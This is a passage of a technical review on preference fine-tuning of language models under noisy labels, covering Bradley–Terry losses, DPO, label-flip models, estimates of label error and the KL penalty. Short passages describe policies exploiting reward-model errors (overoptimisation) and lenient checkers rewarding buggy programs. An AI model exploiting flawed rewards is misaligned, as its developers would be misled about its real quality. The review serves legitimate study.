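# Regularisation of Language Model Fine-Tuning under Noisy Preference Labels

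## Preference labels, their errors and the training objectives

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. People or other AI systems compare two answers to the same prompt and label the better one, and training then makes answers like the preferred ones more probable. Developers use it to teach qualities that people can recognise more easily than they can write down as rules, such as helpfulness, tact or knowing when to refuse. Many of the labels are wrong, so developers also regularise the training by limiting how closely the model follows its data, which can keep it from learning some of the errors. It is less settled whether regularisation also changes what the model comes to favour.

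### From an annotator's choice to a reward

The data are preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a label that marks one answer as better. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. In one pair from this dataset, a user who has been discussing ideas for dates says board games are a great idea and asks, "Are there any others you'd recommend?" In one answer, the assistant calls itself an expert on board games and offers to invent one for the couple. In the other, it suggests activities such as dancing, hiking and cooking together. The original annotator preferred the board-game answer. For *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024), Yeh, Wang and colleagues had three members of their laboratory relabel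 160 pairs from the dataset, and they list this label as a plain mistake.

Training needs some link between a label and the quality of the answers. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every answer y to a prompt x a reward r(x, y), a single number for its quality, and sets the chance that y₁ beats y₂ at

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

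If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. The chance depends only on the gap, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change it.

Nobody observes the rewards, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. This is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Write y_w for the answer that the label marks as the winner and y_l for the loser, whether or not the label is right. The reward-model loss for one pair is then

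−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

Suppose that a half-trained reward model scores the list of activities one point above the board-game answer. A label in favour of the list would give a gap of +1 and a loss of 0.31. The label in the dataset, which wrongly favours the board-game answer, gives a gap of −1 and a loss of 1.31. The size of the gradient is proportional to σ(−gap), which is 0.27 for the first label and 0.73 for the second, so the wrong label produces a gradient 2.7 times as large as the right one would. The loss gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks against their labels, regardless of whether the model or the annotator is mistaken.

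### From a reward to a policy

The policy, π, is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. In the classic procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second step trains the policy to earn high rewards without straying far from the reference model, π_ref, a frozen copy from before preference training. The objective is to maximise

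E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average E runs over prompts and over the policy's own answers. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over those same answers. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise, and the number β sets its price. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for this KL penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

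The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The formula for π* multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then divides by the sum of these products, Z(x), so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Substituting this into the objective for one prompt gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*, so π* maximises the objective.

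A toy case shows what β does. Suppose the two answers about dates are the only possible ones, with reference probabilities of 60% for the board games and 40% for the list of activities. The list is the better answer, and its true reward is one point higher. A reward model trained on wrong labels might instead give the board games the higher reward.

| β | Probability of the list, correct reward | Probability of the list, reversed reward |
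|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 64% | 20% |
| 10 | 42% | 38% |

When β is small, the policy puts nearly all its probability on whichever answer scores higher. A large β keeps the policy close to its initial 40%, so a good reward improves it little and a bad one does it little harm.

Rafailov and colleagues used the same algebra to do without the reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the solved form of the reward above. Subtract the reward of y_l from that of y_w, and the awkward term β log Z(x) cancels, because both answers share a prompt. What remains is βh, where

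h = log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)).

This h is the log-ratio margin: how much more the policy favours the labelled winner over the loser than the reference model does. Putting z = βh into the Bradley–Terry model in place of the reward gap gives the DPO loss,

−log σ(z).

The KL penalty no longer appears as a separate term. Its strength β survives as the factor that multiplies h.

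At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so h = 0 and every pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the board-game answer relative to the reference model and halves that of the list. The margin h becomes log 4, about 1.39. With β = 0.5, z is 0.69 and σ(z) is two thirds, so the loss has fallen to 0.41 even though the policy has moved towards the worse answer. The next step raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l with a weight of σ(−z), which has fallen from one half at the start to one third.

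### Three models of label error

Researchers who study wrong labels usually introduce them deliberately, because otherwise they wouldn't know which labels are wrong. The flip rate, ε, is the share of preference pairs whose label marks the worse answer as better. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) describes three ways to reach a given flip rate. In all three, g is the gap in true reward between the better and the worse answer.

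The simplest way to simulate label errors is to swap the two answers in each pair with the same probability ε, regardless of their content. This random noise represents slips of attention, and it remains the common choice in experiments. For example, *PLC-DPO* (2026), a study of label correction, swaps pairs independently at rates from 0 to 30%.

Labels can also become more random as the gap g between the two rewards shrinks. In this stochastic model, the label is correct with probability σ(g/γ) and wrong with probability σ(−g/γ), so a higher "temperature" γ moves the error rate for every pair closer to 1/2. Gao and colleagues use the model to represent the uncertainty of human judges. Im and Li (2025) analyse the same model in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, where they call it uncertain preference data.

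The last method simulates labels from an imperfect reward model. It adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation δ to each answer's true reward, then labels the answer with the higher score as preferred. The difference between the two errors has variance 2δ², so if the true rewards differ by g, the label is wrong with probability Φ(−g/(δ√2)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

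| Reward gap g | Fixed flip rate, ε = 20% | Stochastic, γ = 1 | Gaussian, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 48% | 47% |
| 1 | 20% | 27% | 24% |
| 3 | 20% | 5% | 2% |

The stochastic and Gaussian errors occur mostly on pairs of answers that are close in quality, where a wrong label does the least harm. A fixed flip rate also affects pairs in which one answer is plainly dangerous or false. None of the three produces systematic noise, meaning errors that depend on the content of the answers or on the labeller and so bias the labels in a consistent direction. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the familiar examples of labellers who favour longer answers and labellers who favour fluent but wrong ones. The Gaussian model is a somewhat optimistic approximation of a reward model because it draws a new error for each answer, whereas a real reward model tends to repeat its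 errors on similar answers.

With γ = 1, the stochastic model is the Bradley–Terry model, so part of what Gao and colleagues count as noise is variation that the standard losses already assume. They treated a large reward model as the ground truth and raised γ until the flip rate reached each target. On summaries of Reddit posts, γ = 0.9 gave 20% and γ = 1.25 gave 25%. On Anthropic's dialogues, γ = 0.75 gave 25% and γ = 1.06 gave 30%. As a rough estimate, labels that followed Bradley–Terry perfectly would therefore mark the worse answer as better in a little over 20% of the summary pairs and nearly 30% of the dialogue pairs.

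Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, instead draw a label from the Bradley–Terry model and then flip it with probability ε. If 90% of labels favour an answer before flipping and ε is 20%, then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, favour it afterwards. An ε of 20% therefore means more wrong labels here than under Gao and colleagues' definition.

### How many real labels are wrong

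Gao and colleagues estimate from a table of published figures that 20 to 40% of real preference pairs are noisy. The noise rate is 19 to 37% for human labels on MT-bench, a set of 80 questions for chatbots. It ranges from 15% to just over 41% for labels from AI judges across several datasets, and from 21 to 37% for labels from reward models.

Many of these numbers measure how often judges disagree, not how often a label is wrong. The MT-bench figures come originally from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which defines agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen judges give the same verdict on a random question. Its human judges were mostly graduate students, not the crowd workers that Gao and colleagues mention. When two people disagree about a pair that has one better answer, only one of them is wrong. If each errs independently with probability ε,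 they disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε), so disagreement of 19 to 37% corresponds to an error rate of about 11 to 25% per label.

Some of the disagreement between labellers looks like error. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Some of that increase may be conformity, but its size suggests that people had missed things.

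Estimates of label noise in HH-RLHF come from several different methods. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers about 63% of the time. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the data and averaged their scores, which favoured the rejected answer in about 25% of pairs. When they reversed the labels of the lowest-scoring pairs and trained on those pairs again, accuracy on held-out pairs improved, which is better evidence of real errors than the averaged scores alone. Yeh and colleagues relabelled 160 pairs and found the rejected answer better than the chosen one in 25% of them, though chance alone could move that figure by about seven points either way. Im and Li cite these last two studies for their statement that the dataset contains more than 25% noise.

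Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a program that flags probable label errors, on five datasets. Among these, it flagged 39% of HH-RLHF, 6% of UltraFeedback, 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF and 48% of SHP, which contains Reddit users' preferences. The SHP figure is close to the 50% expected from chance, so it may mean only that Cleanlab could hardly predict the votes. Preference data has no single noise rate, so an experiment with 20 or 30% noise represents some datasets much better than others.

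### Disagreement without error

In the board-game pair, "any others" may mean other things to do on a date, as Yeh and colleagues read it, or other board games, and on the second reading the annotator's choice is at least defensible. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that such cases are common. In two datasets where several people labelled each pair, annotators clearly diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The researchers sorted a sample of these disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, an underspecified prompt in 20% and 22%, and outright errors in the answers in 14% and 24%.

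The labelling form also creates errors, because the original annotators had to pick a winner even when both answers gave harmful advice or false information. Neither label is right for such a pair, so flipping the label doesn't correct it. Yeh and colleagues gave their own annotators the option "both are bad", which they chose for another 25% of the pairs.

Annotators also contradict themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for annotators who had scored the same exchange more than once. One scored a greeting and its routine reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many such responses express no preference at all.

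Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that ordinary preference data cannot distinguish these situations. When anonymous labels on a pair split evenly, every annotator may be choosing at random, two camps of equal size may hold firm and opposite views, or nobody may have a preference but the form requires a choice. All three produce the same data, however many labels one collects. Two different annotators disagree half the time in every case, but asking the same people twice reveals the camps, because their members give the same answer both times. The rate of disagreement between annotators minus the rate within annotators is half of the lasting variation between people. An option to abstain shows when annotators have no preference. Widely used datasets rarely include repeated questions, so ε is in practice an assumption. Chowdhury and colleagues treat it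 as known in their proofs and tune it on held-out data in their experiments.

### What regularisation acts on

Overfitting happens when a model fits the particular labels in its training data at the expense of its performance on unseen pairs. Usually, the training loss keeps falling while the loss on held-out pairs rises. This can happen even without wrong labels. Wang and colleagues saw it when they trained a reward model on the tenth of HH-RLHF with the strongest preferences, and the model learned surface patterns. Wrong labels make overfitting more harmful because a model that fits its training data perfectly also fits the errors.

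Regularisation is any change to training that favours some solutions over others for reasons besides their fit to the labels, usually in the hope of better results on new data. The techniques differ in what they act on:

- Penalties on the outputs compare the policy's probabilities with those of the reference model and charge for the difference. The KL penalty is the main example. Two sets of weights that produce the same probabilities pay the same price.
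- Changes to the loss or its targets alter what counts as a good fit. Label smoothing trains towards a softened target, such as 90% for the labelled winner instead of 100%. Other methods replace the curve itself. Im and Li write the whole family as f(z), with −log σ(z) for DPO, (z − ½)² for a method called IPO and max(0, 1 − z) for one called SLiC.
- Limits on the weights restrict how far the model's parameters can move. Weight decay pulls them towards zero at each step. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains only a low-rank change to them, which has far fewer free parameters. Stopping early ends the run before the weights have travelled far.

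The categories overlap. In DPO, the KL penalty coefficient β is part of the loss, so raising it changes both the penalty on the outputs and how the model fits the preference labels.

Most experiments judge a regulariser by accuracy on held-out pairs or by how often the trained model's answers beat those of the reference model. Neither measures learned values, which are the model's stable tendencies to favour some outcomes, stances or kinds of answer, as measured by what it does and says. The term does not imply that the model has feelings or motives. A habit of staying on the user's last topic across many prompts and wordings would count as a value, but a single reply about board games would not. A reward model could rank 75% of held-out pairs correctly both with and without a regulariser, while the resulting policies differ in answer length or refusal rate.

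When a regulariser changes a model's values, it may do so by changing the optimum of the objective, which is the policy that training would reach with unlimited time. The KL penalty does this. Without it, the optimal policy gives only the highest-scoring answer. A regulariser may instead change the course of training. Early stopping leaves the loss and its optimum unchanged but ends the run partway, so the model has only what it learns first. Or a regulariser may only weaken the effect of training, so that the model moves in the same direction but less far. One test for this is to compare the regularised model with an unregularised one that has moved the same distance from the reference model. If both favour the same things, the regulariser has done no more than shorter training would.

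A technique can fit more than one of these descriptions. In the toy case above, each β gives a different optimum, but with the reversed reward the better answer ends below its original 40% at every β, though a stronger penalty makes the drop smaller.

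## What wrong labels do to a model

Wrong labels shift the average label, and more data of the same kind doesn't undo that shift. They are also individual false examples, which a model can memorise when it has few other examples to counteract them.

### Random flips with unlimited data

Suppose people prefer answer y₁ to y₂ with probability p, and random noise then reverses each label with probability ε, as Chowdhury and colleagues assume. The dataset records a win for y₁ when people prefer y₁ and the label survives, or when they prefer y₂ and the label flips. The observed win probability is therefore

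p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = (1 − 2ε)p + ε.

Every win probability moves towards 1/2, and its distance from 1/2 shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ε. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, proved that the policy that minimises the expected DPO loss on such data reproduces these shrunken probabilities instead of the true ones. The same holds for a reward model. The Bradley–Terry model turns a win probability p into a reward gap of log(p/(1 − p)), so the inferred gaps come out too small. With ε = 20%:

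| True win probability | Observed win probability | True reward gap | Inferred reward gap | Share of the gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 60% |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 0.99 | 0.794 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 29% |

Wrong labels don't change which answer ranks higher as long as the flip rate ε is below 50%, but they shrink the inferred gap between answers. Strong preferences shrink the most because the inferred gap can never exceed log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 at a flip rate of 20%. An answer that people reject 99 times in 100 then looks only slightly worse than one they reject 9 times in 10.

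The effect of wrong labels on the policy depends on β. Suppose the reference model assigns equal probability to two answers, but people prefer one of them 99% of the time. With β = 1, DPO would leave the worse answer with 1% of their combined probability if trained on clean labels, and 21% if trained on the noisy labels. With β = 0.1, the log-odds gap between the answers is ten times as large, so even with noisy labels the worse answer's share falls to about one in 700,000.

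Flips also produce data that no set of rewards can fit exactly. If A beats B by 2.20 and B beats C by 2.20, then A should beat C by 4.39, allowing for rounding. At ε = 20%, the observed gaps are 1.05, 1.05 and 1.34, and the first two no longer add up to the third.

### Memorising single labels

The flip formula describes an average over many labels, but most pairs in a preference dataset have only one label. The loss on such a pair, −log σ(gap), keeps falling as the gap grows in the labelled direction, even if the label is wrong.

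If two of ten similar pairs about ideas for dates have flipped labels, a model that treats all ten alike predicts a win probability of 80%, in line with the formula. A model with enough capacity to distinguish the pairs can reach a lower loss by fitting all ten labels, including the two errors. Its prediction for a new pair then depends on which of the ten that pair resembles.

One might hope to catch the errors by looking for pairs with a high loss. Liang and colleagues showed why this is difficult with DPO. Take one correctly labelled pair and one flipped pair, and let P₁ and P₂ be the true probabilities of the better answers. The clean pair is certain to have the lower loss only if the model's probabilities are within

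δ < ½(1 − 2ε)(P₁ + P₂ − 1)

of the values they would have at the optimum. With 30% flips and answers that people prefer 60% of the time, δ is 4 percentage points, which is a lot to ask of a model halfway through training. A model that trains for long enough to memorise its data has a low loss on both pairs.

### A guarantee for short training

Im and Li proved that a model can tolerate many flips if training is short and the data are well separated. In their simplified setting, every prompt has the same two possible replies. One reply is right for "positive" prompts and the other for "negative" prompts. The model represents each prompt as a vector of length one in d dimensions, and only its last layer learns. The vectors of each class cluster around a mean direction μ, with density proportional to exp(κμᵀx), which is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the bell curve on a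 sphere. Three quantities describe the data:

- γ = 2κ/d, which is larger when each class is more tightly concentrated
- 2φ, the angle between the two mean directions
- N, the number of training pairs, half from each class

Training lasts for a time t of at most sin(δ)τ/(4β²D), where τ is the inverse of the learning rate, D bounds the curvature of the loss and δ is now a small constant. This keeps the loss within a constant factor of its starting value. The theorem also requires N ≥ 25, d ≥ 64 and a sufficiently large φ with tan φ ≤ √(log N). If the flip rate satisfies

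ε ≤ ½ − O( ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N) ),

then, with probability at least 1 − 4/N − 8/(N²d²), the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly is at most

c · exp( −dγ² / (5(2 + γ)) )

for some constant c. The bound on the error doesn't contain ε. Below the limit, flips barely matter, and the limit itself approaches 50% as N grows.

At the start of training, every pair has z = 0, so right and wrong labels pull on the weights equally hard. Their combined pull points along the difference between the average "positive" vector and the average "negative" vector. Random flips at rate ε multiply the length of that difference by 1 − 2ε without changing its direction, apart from chance imbalances that shrink as N grows. When the classes are poorly concentrated or separated, the number of pairs needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)². That is at least 2.8 times as many pairs at 20% flips,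 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

A lemma in the proof limits the fraction of flipped labels to ½ − (3(2 + γ)/(2γ))√(log N / N), where N is the number of pairs. With γ = 2, the limit is about 1% for 200 pairs and 31.5% for 2,000. With γ = ½, it is only 4% for 2,000 pairs. The theorem covers the beginning of training, before the model has had time to fit individual labels. Early stopping also relies on this delay.

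Im and Li then fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs on statements that express a particular trait or its opposite. They varied the flip rate ε from 0 to 50% in steps of five points and averaged the results over ten runs. They measured separation as the distance between the two classes' average vectors, which was 5.1 for statements about a desire to remove safety precautions and 18.3 for statements about a willingness to make acausal trades (deals between agents that cannot communicate). Test accuracy remained high up to a larger flip rate for the acausal-trade statements than for the safety statements, where it soon began to fall almost linearly towards 50%.

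The curves for DPO, IPO and SLiC had much the same shape. At z = 0 each loss gives every pair the same slope, so the choice of loss affects the size of the first step but not its direction. The choice of model mattered more, with the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B separating both traits best and being the most robust, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B separated them worst and was the least robust. These tasks are easy and have short replies, and pairs of long answers that differ in several ways may be much harder to separate.

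### Reward models trained on corrupted labels

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested reward models on harder data, swapping the labels of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF. Wu trained DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) for one epoch each, and kept the original labels on the 8,552 test pairs. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points at 10% swaps, 2.5 at 20%, 4.5 at 30% and 17.4 at 50%, where it reached chance. The average reward gap between the two responses in a test pair shrank much sooner, halving at 16.3% swaps for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma, according to Wu's fitted curves.

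The flip formula predicts that small gaps halve when 25% of labels are swapped and that large gaps halve at a lower swap rate. DeBERTa fits this prediction. Gemma's gap halved at a swap rate above 25%, so the model had probably not reached the formula's optimum after one epoch. HH-RLHF also contained errors before the swaps. If 25% of its labels were already wrong, swapping 16.3% at random would bring the total to only about 33%, because some swaps would correct errors.

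The share of test pairs that DeBERTa ranked correctly with high confidence fell from 39% to almost zero when 50% of labels were swapped, while the share it ranked wrongly with high confidence did not rise. The correlation between its scores and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. With 50% swapped, the labels carried no information, and the rank correlation was 0.39.

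The harm from wrong labels depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many. Wu compared swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps against swapping those on the 30% with the largest. The small-gap swaps nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while the large-gap swaps left it mostly intact. This experiment is closer to systematic noise because it reversed every label in one part of the data, whereas a single flip on a close pair should do little harm. The result is hard to reconcile with the gain Wang and colleagues got from reversing the lowest-scoring pairs.

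Wu had reason to suspect the close pairs because of an experiment in which he asked 50 people to choose between answers and then justify some of their choices. In 200 cases, the page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and in 91% of those they did not object. In about a fifth of the cases, people praised features that only the swapped answer had, while in about a third they described the answer they had actually picked. This effect, known as choice blindness, suggests that many preferences are weak. The experiment does not measure how many labels are wrong, because the participants had recorded their choices before the swap.

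Some datasets record the strength of a preference as well as its direction. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained reward models on HelpSteer2, which has seven levels from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". They corrupted between 25% and 100% of the labels, by moving each one up or down a level or replacing it with a random level. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models.

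| Share of labels corrupted | Moved by one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Moving a label by one level can turn a slight preference into a tie but cannot reverse it. Moves up and down are equally likely, so they mostly average out. Afsharrad and colleagues call this "systematic shift noise", but it differs from the noise of a labeller who always exaggerates. A random replacement reverses the preference three times in seven, so the 50% row corresponds to about 21% reversed labels. The model trained on 100% moved labels scored higher than the one trained on clean labels, which suggests that differences of a few points here are partly due to chance.

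Wrong labels may harm policies trained with DPO more than they harm reward models. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), as more labels were flipped, accuracy dropped faster for DPO and SimPO, a variant without a reference model, than for methods designed for noisy labels. Gao and colleagues measured the win rates of trained policies, which can fall much faster than these accuracy figures suggest.

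### What held-out accuracy misses

Accuracy on held-out pairs depends only on which answer gets the higher score. Random flips shrink the gap between the scores but, on average, do not change its sign, so accuracy does not measure the main effect of the noise. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) flipped 30% of the labels in four datasets and trained four reward models on each. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, while their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. On one dataset the predictions became better calibrated (closer to the observed frequencies), presumably because the model trained on the original labels had been overconfident.

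"79% of peak accuracy" understates the loss, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If a model's peak is 70%, then 79% of that is about 55%, so the model has lost most of its advantage over guessing.

Wrong labels can also change many of a model's rankings without lowering its accuracy much. With 10% of the labels swapped, Wu's DeBERTa models ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the models trained on the original labels, but accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Most of the changes must have offset each other, with some pairs going from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Part of the 11% may be ordinary variation between training runs.

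Held-out labels are usually noisy too, and the flip formula also applies to them. If a share ε of the held-out labels is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of (1 − 2ε)a + ε. With 25% of these labels wrong, a fall in true accuracy from 90% to 80% lowers measured accuracy from 70% to 65%.

Accuracy also counts small and large errors equally. Afsharrad and colleagues compared a standard Bradley–Terry reward model with one that used the strength of each preference. On RewardBench, the standard model made 433 errors with an average size of 3.8, while the other made 282 with an average size of 0.5. Some of the difference in size may come from the scale of the two models' scores, since only one model had a penalty that constrained its scale. Training a policy against a reward model still favours answers with inflated scores, so the policy is most likely to exploit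 large errors.

Wu checked for such effects by generating 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and selecting the one each reward model scored highest. A model trained on the original labels rated the 50%-swap model's selections no better than random ones. Yet the scores the 50%-swap model gave its own selections rose steadily as it had more answers to choose from.

### What reward models memorise

Held-out pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs, so a model can score well on them by learning quirks of the dataset. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this on two human preference datasets, PRISM and COMMUNITY, without flipping any labels. They trained 25 copies of a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B, leaving out each fifth of the users' data in turn, so that each pair was in the training data of 20 copies and absent from five.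 They defined memorisation as the average probability that copies trained on a pair give to its labelled winner, minus the average for copies not trained on it.

Memorisation was strongest for pairs whose two answers users had scored far apart. The models became very confident about these pairs if they had trained on them, but were hardly better than usual at similar pairs they hadn't seen. In PRISM, the models also learned to recognise which of 21 language models had written an answer. In COMMUNITY, they memorised preferences from a group of users who had almost all joined in a second round of recruitment. Such features help on held-out pairs from the same dataset but may be useless on other data.

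The models also learned simple rules, such as favouring longer answers and answers that comply with the request. They applied these rules to new pairs and memorised the exceptions, such as pairs where the preferred answer was a single word or a refusal. These findings are associations from a regression, and the individual estimates are noisy because each pair had only five held-out models. The overall pattern was the same in a larger model.

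This makes memorisation an unreliable sign of a wrong label. The model can fit a wrong label that favours the longer answer without memorising it, because the label agrees with the rule, whereas it has to memorise a correct label that breaks the rule by favouring a short answer or a refusal. A regulariser that only suppresses memorisation could therefore prevent the model from learning correct exceptions as well as errors.

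### Wrong answer keys

Some training replaces human preferences with answers that a program can check, such as the result of a maths problem. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model usually writes a group of answers to each problem, a checker marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives a counterpart to the factor 1 − 2ε. If the checker accepts a share ρ₊ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ₋ of right ones, errors scale the learning signal by

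J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋.

When both error rates equal ε, J is 1 − 2ε. In the model of *Rate or Fate?* (2026), right answers take over if J is positive and wrong ones take over if it is negative. A positive J below 1 only slows learning, and the experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) are broadly consistent with this.

Average performance can still hide problems. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training on programming tasks whose tests were too lenient. Average held-out performance stayed within a margin set in advance, but nearly half of the reward given to wrong programs went to programs with real bugs.

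Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that tolerance of wrong labels varied sharply between models and subjects. They generally trained on 2,048 problems, and replaced a share of the correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Up to 30% wrong answers made little difference in most settings. Qwen models still improved on maths and science with 70% wrong answers. Llama models deteriorated on those subjects when 50% or more of the answers were wrong, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles. Llama's training reward on maths was almost the same at every noise level, which suggests that it fitted wrong answers as easily as right ones. After further training on mathematical text and worked reasoning, a Llama model did improve with 70% wrong answers.

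No method could learn the right order from preference pairs with 70% random flips, because each pair has only two responses and every flip favours the worse one. A maths problem, by contrast, has many wrong answers, and a faulty key rewards only one. If 70% of keys are faulty and 30% of the model's wrong answers match the faulty key, the checker accepts 30% of right answers and 21% of wrong ones, so J (the difference between these rates) is still slightly positive on average.

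Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the most striking claims of robustness. Shao and colleagues had reported that training on 100% wrong answers came within 5% of clean training on MATH-500, a set of maths problems. Zhu and Kang rechecked that data and found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers were right. When they removed those answers and trained on the rest, accuracy was 9% lower than with clean data, and no better than when the model was rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The faulty answer keys in Rahman and colleagues' study also came from the models' own answers, so some of them may have been right.

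Zhu and Kang found similar losses from real human mistakes. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5 to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, had reported gains from adjusting rewards for the checker's error rates. Zhu and Kang tested one of these corrections and several other changes to the algorithm on maths problems with 50% wrong answers, but none did noticeably better than the basic method. The corrections assume that errors occur independently, whereas these errors depended on the question.

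## The KL penalty under noisy labels

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most RLHF implementations still use a KL penalty, mainly to stop the policy from exploiting flaws in the reward model. Wrong labels are one source of those flaws. How much a stronger penalty helps against wrong labels depends on the kind of error and on where in training the penalty acts.

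### After the reward model has learned the errors

In two-stage training, the reward model fits the labels before the penalty plays any part. The penalty then limits how far the policy follows the resulting scores, but it can't turn a wrong score into a right one. For two answers to the same prompt, the exact solution of the penalised objective gives

log-odds under π* = log-odds under π_ref + (reward gap)/β.

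The reward gap affects the policy only through its ratio to β, so shrinking the gap has the same effect as raising β. By the flip formula, 20% random flips reduce the gap for a 90% preference from 2.20 to 1.05. For this pair, training on the noisy rewards with β = 0.1 therefore has the same effect as training on correct rewards with β = 0.21. Undoing the shrinkage would take a β of about 0.048 for this pair, 0.060 for a 60% preference and 0.029 for a 99% preference, so no single value corrects all three.

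With random flips and plenty of data, a stronger penalty makes the problem worse. The penalty is more useful when the reward model overrates particular answers, because training makes those answers more likely. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this with reward models of 44 million parameters, trained on preference data with 25% or 35% label noise. With a single reward model and 25% noise, overoptimisation was visible by a KL divergence of 150. The paper also tested combining several reward models, which changes the reward itself, something a penalty alone can't do. With the combined models and a small penalty of 0.01, quality stayed close to its best for 10,000 steps.

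### The two roles of β in DPO

In DPO, β affects how the policy learns from the labels. If a share p of the labels on a pair favours one answer, the expected loss is lowest when σ(βh) = p, where h is the margin in favour of that answer. The target margin is therefore

h = logit(p)/β, where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)).

But β also scales the gradient. The slope of the loss −log σ(βh) with respect to h has size βσ(−βh), which is β/2 at the start of training. For a pair on which people prefer one answer 90% of the time:

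| β | Slope at the start | Target h, no flips | Target h, 20% flips | Target h, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 22.0 | 10.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the target margin five times smaller but the initial gradient five times larger. On a pair with a single label, the gradient at β = 0.5 stays larger until h reaches about 5. A short run with a high β can therefore move the policy further from the reference model than an equally short run with a low β. This effect also depends on the optimiser. Adam, for instance, divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, which cancels much of a constant factor like β.

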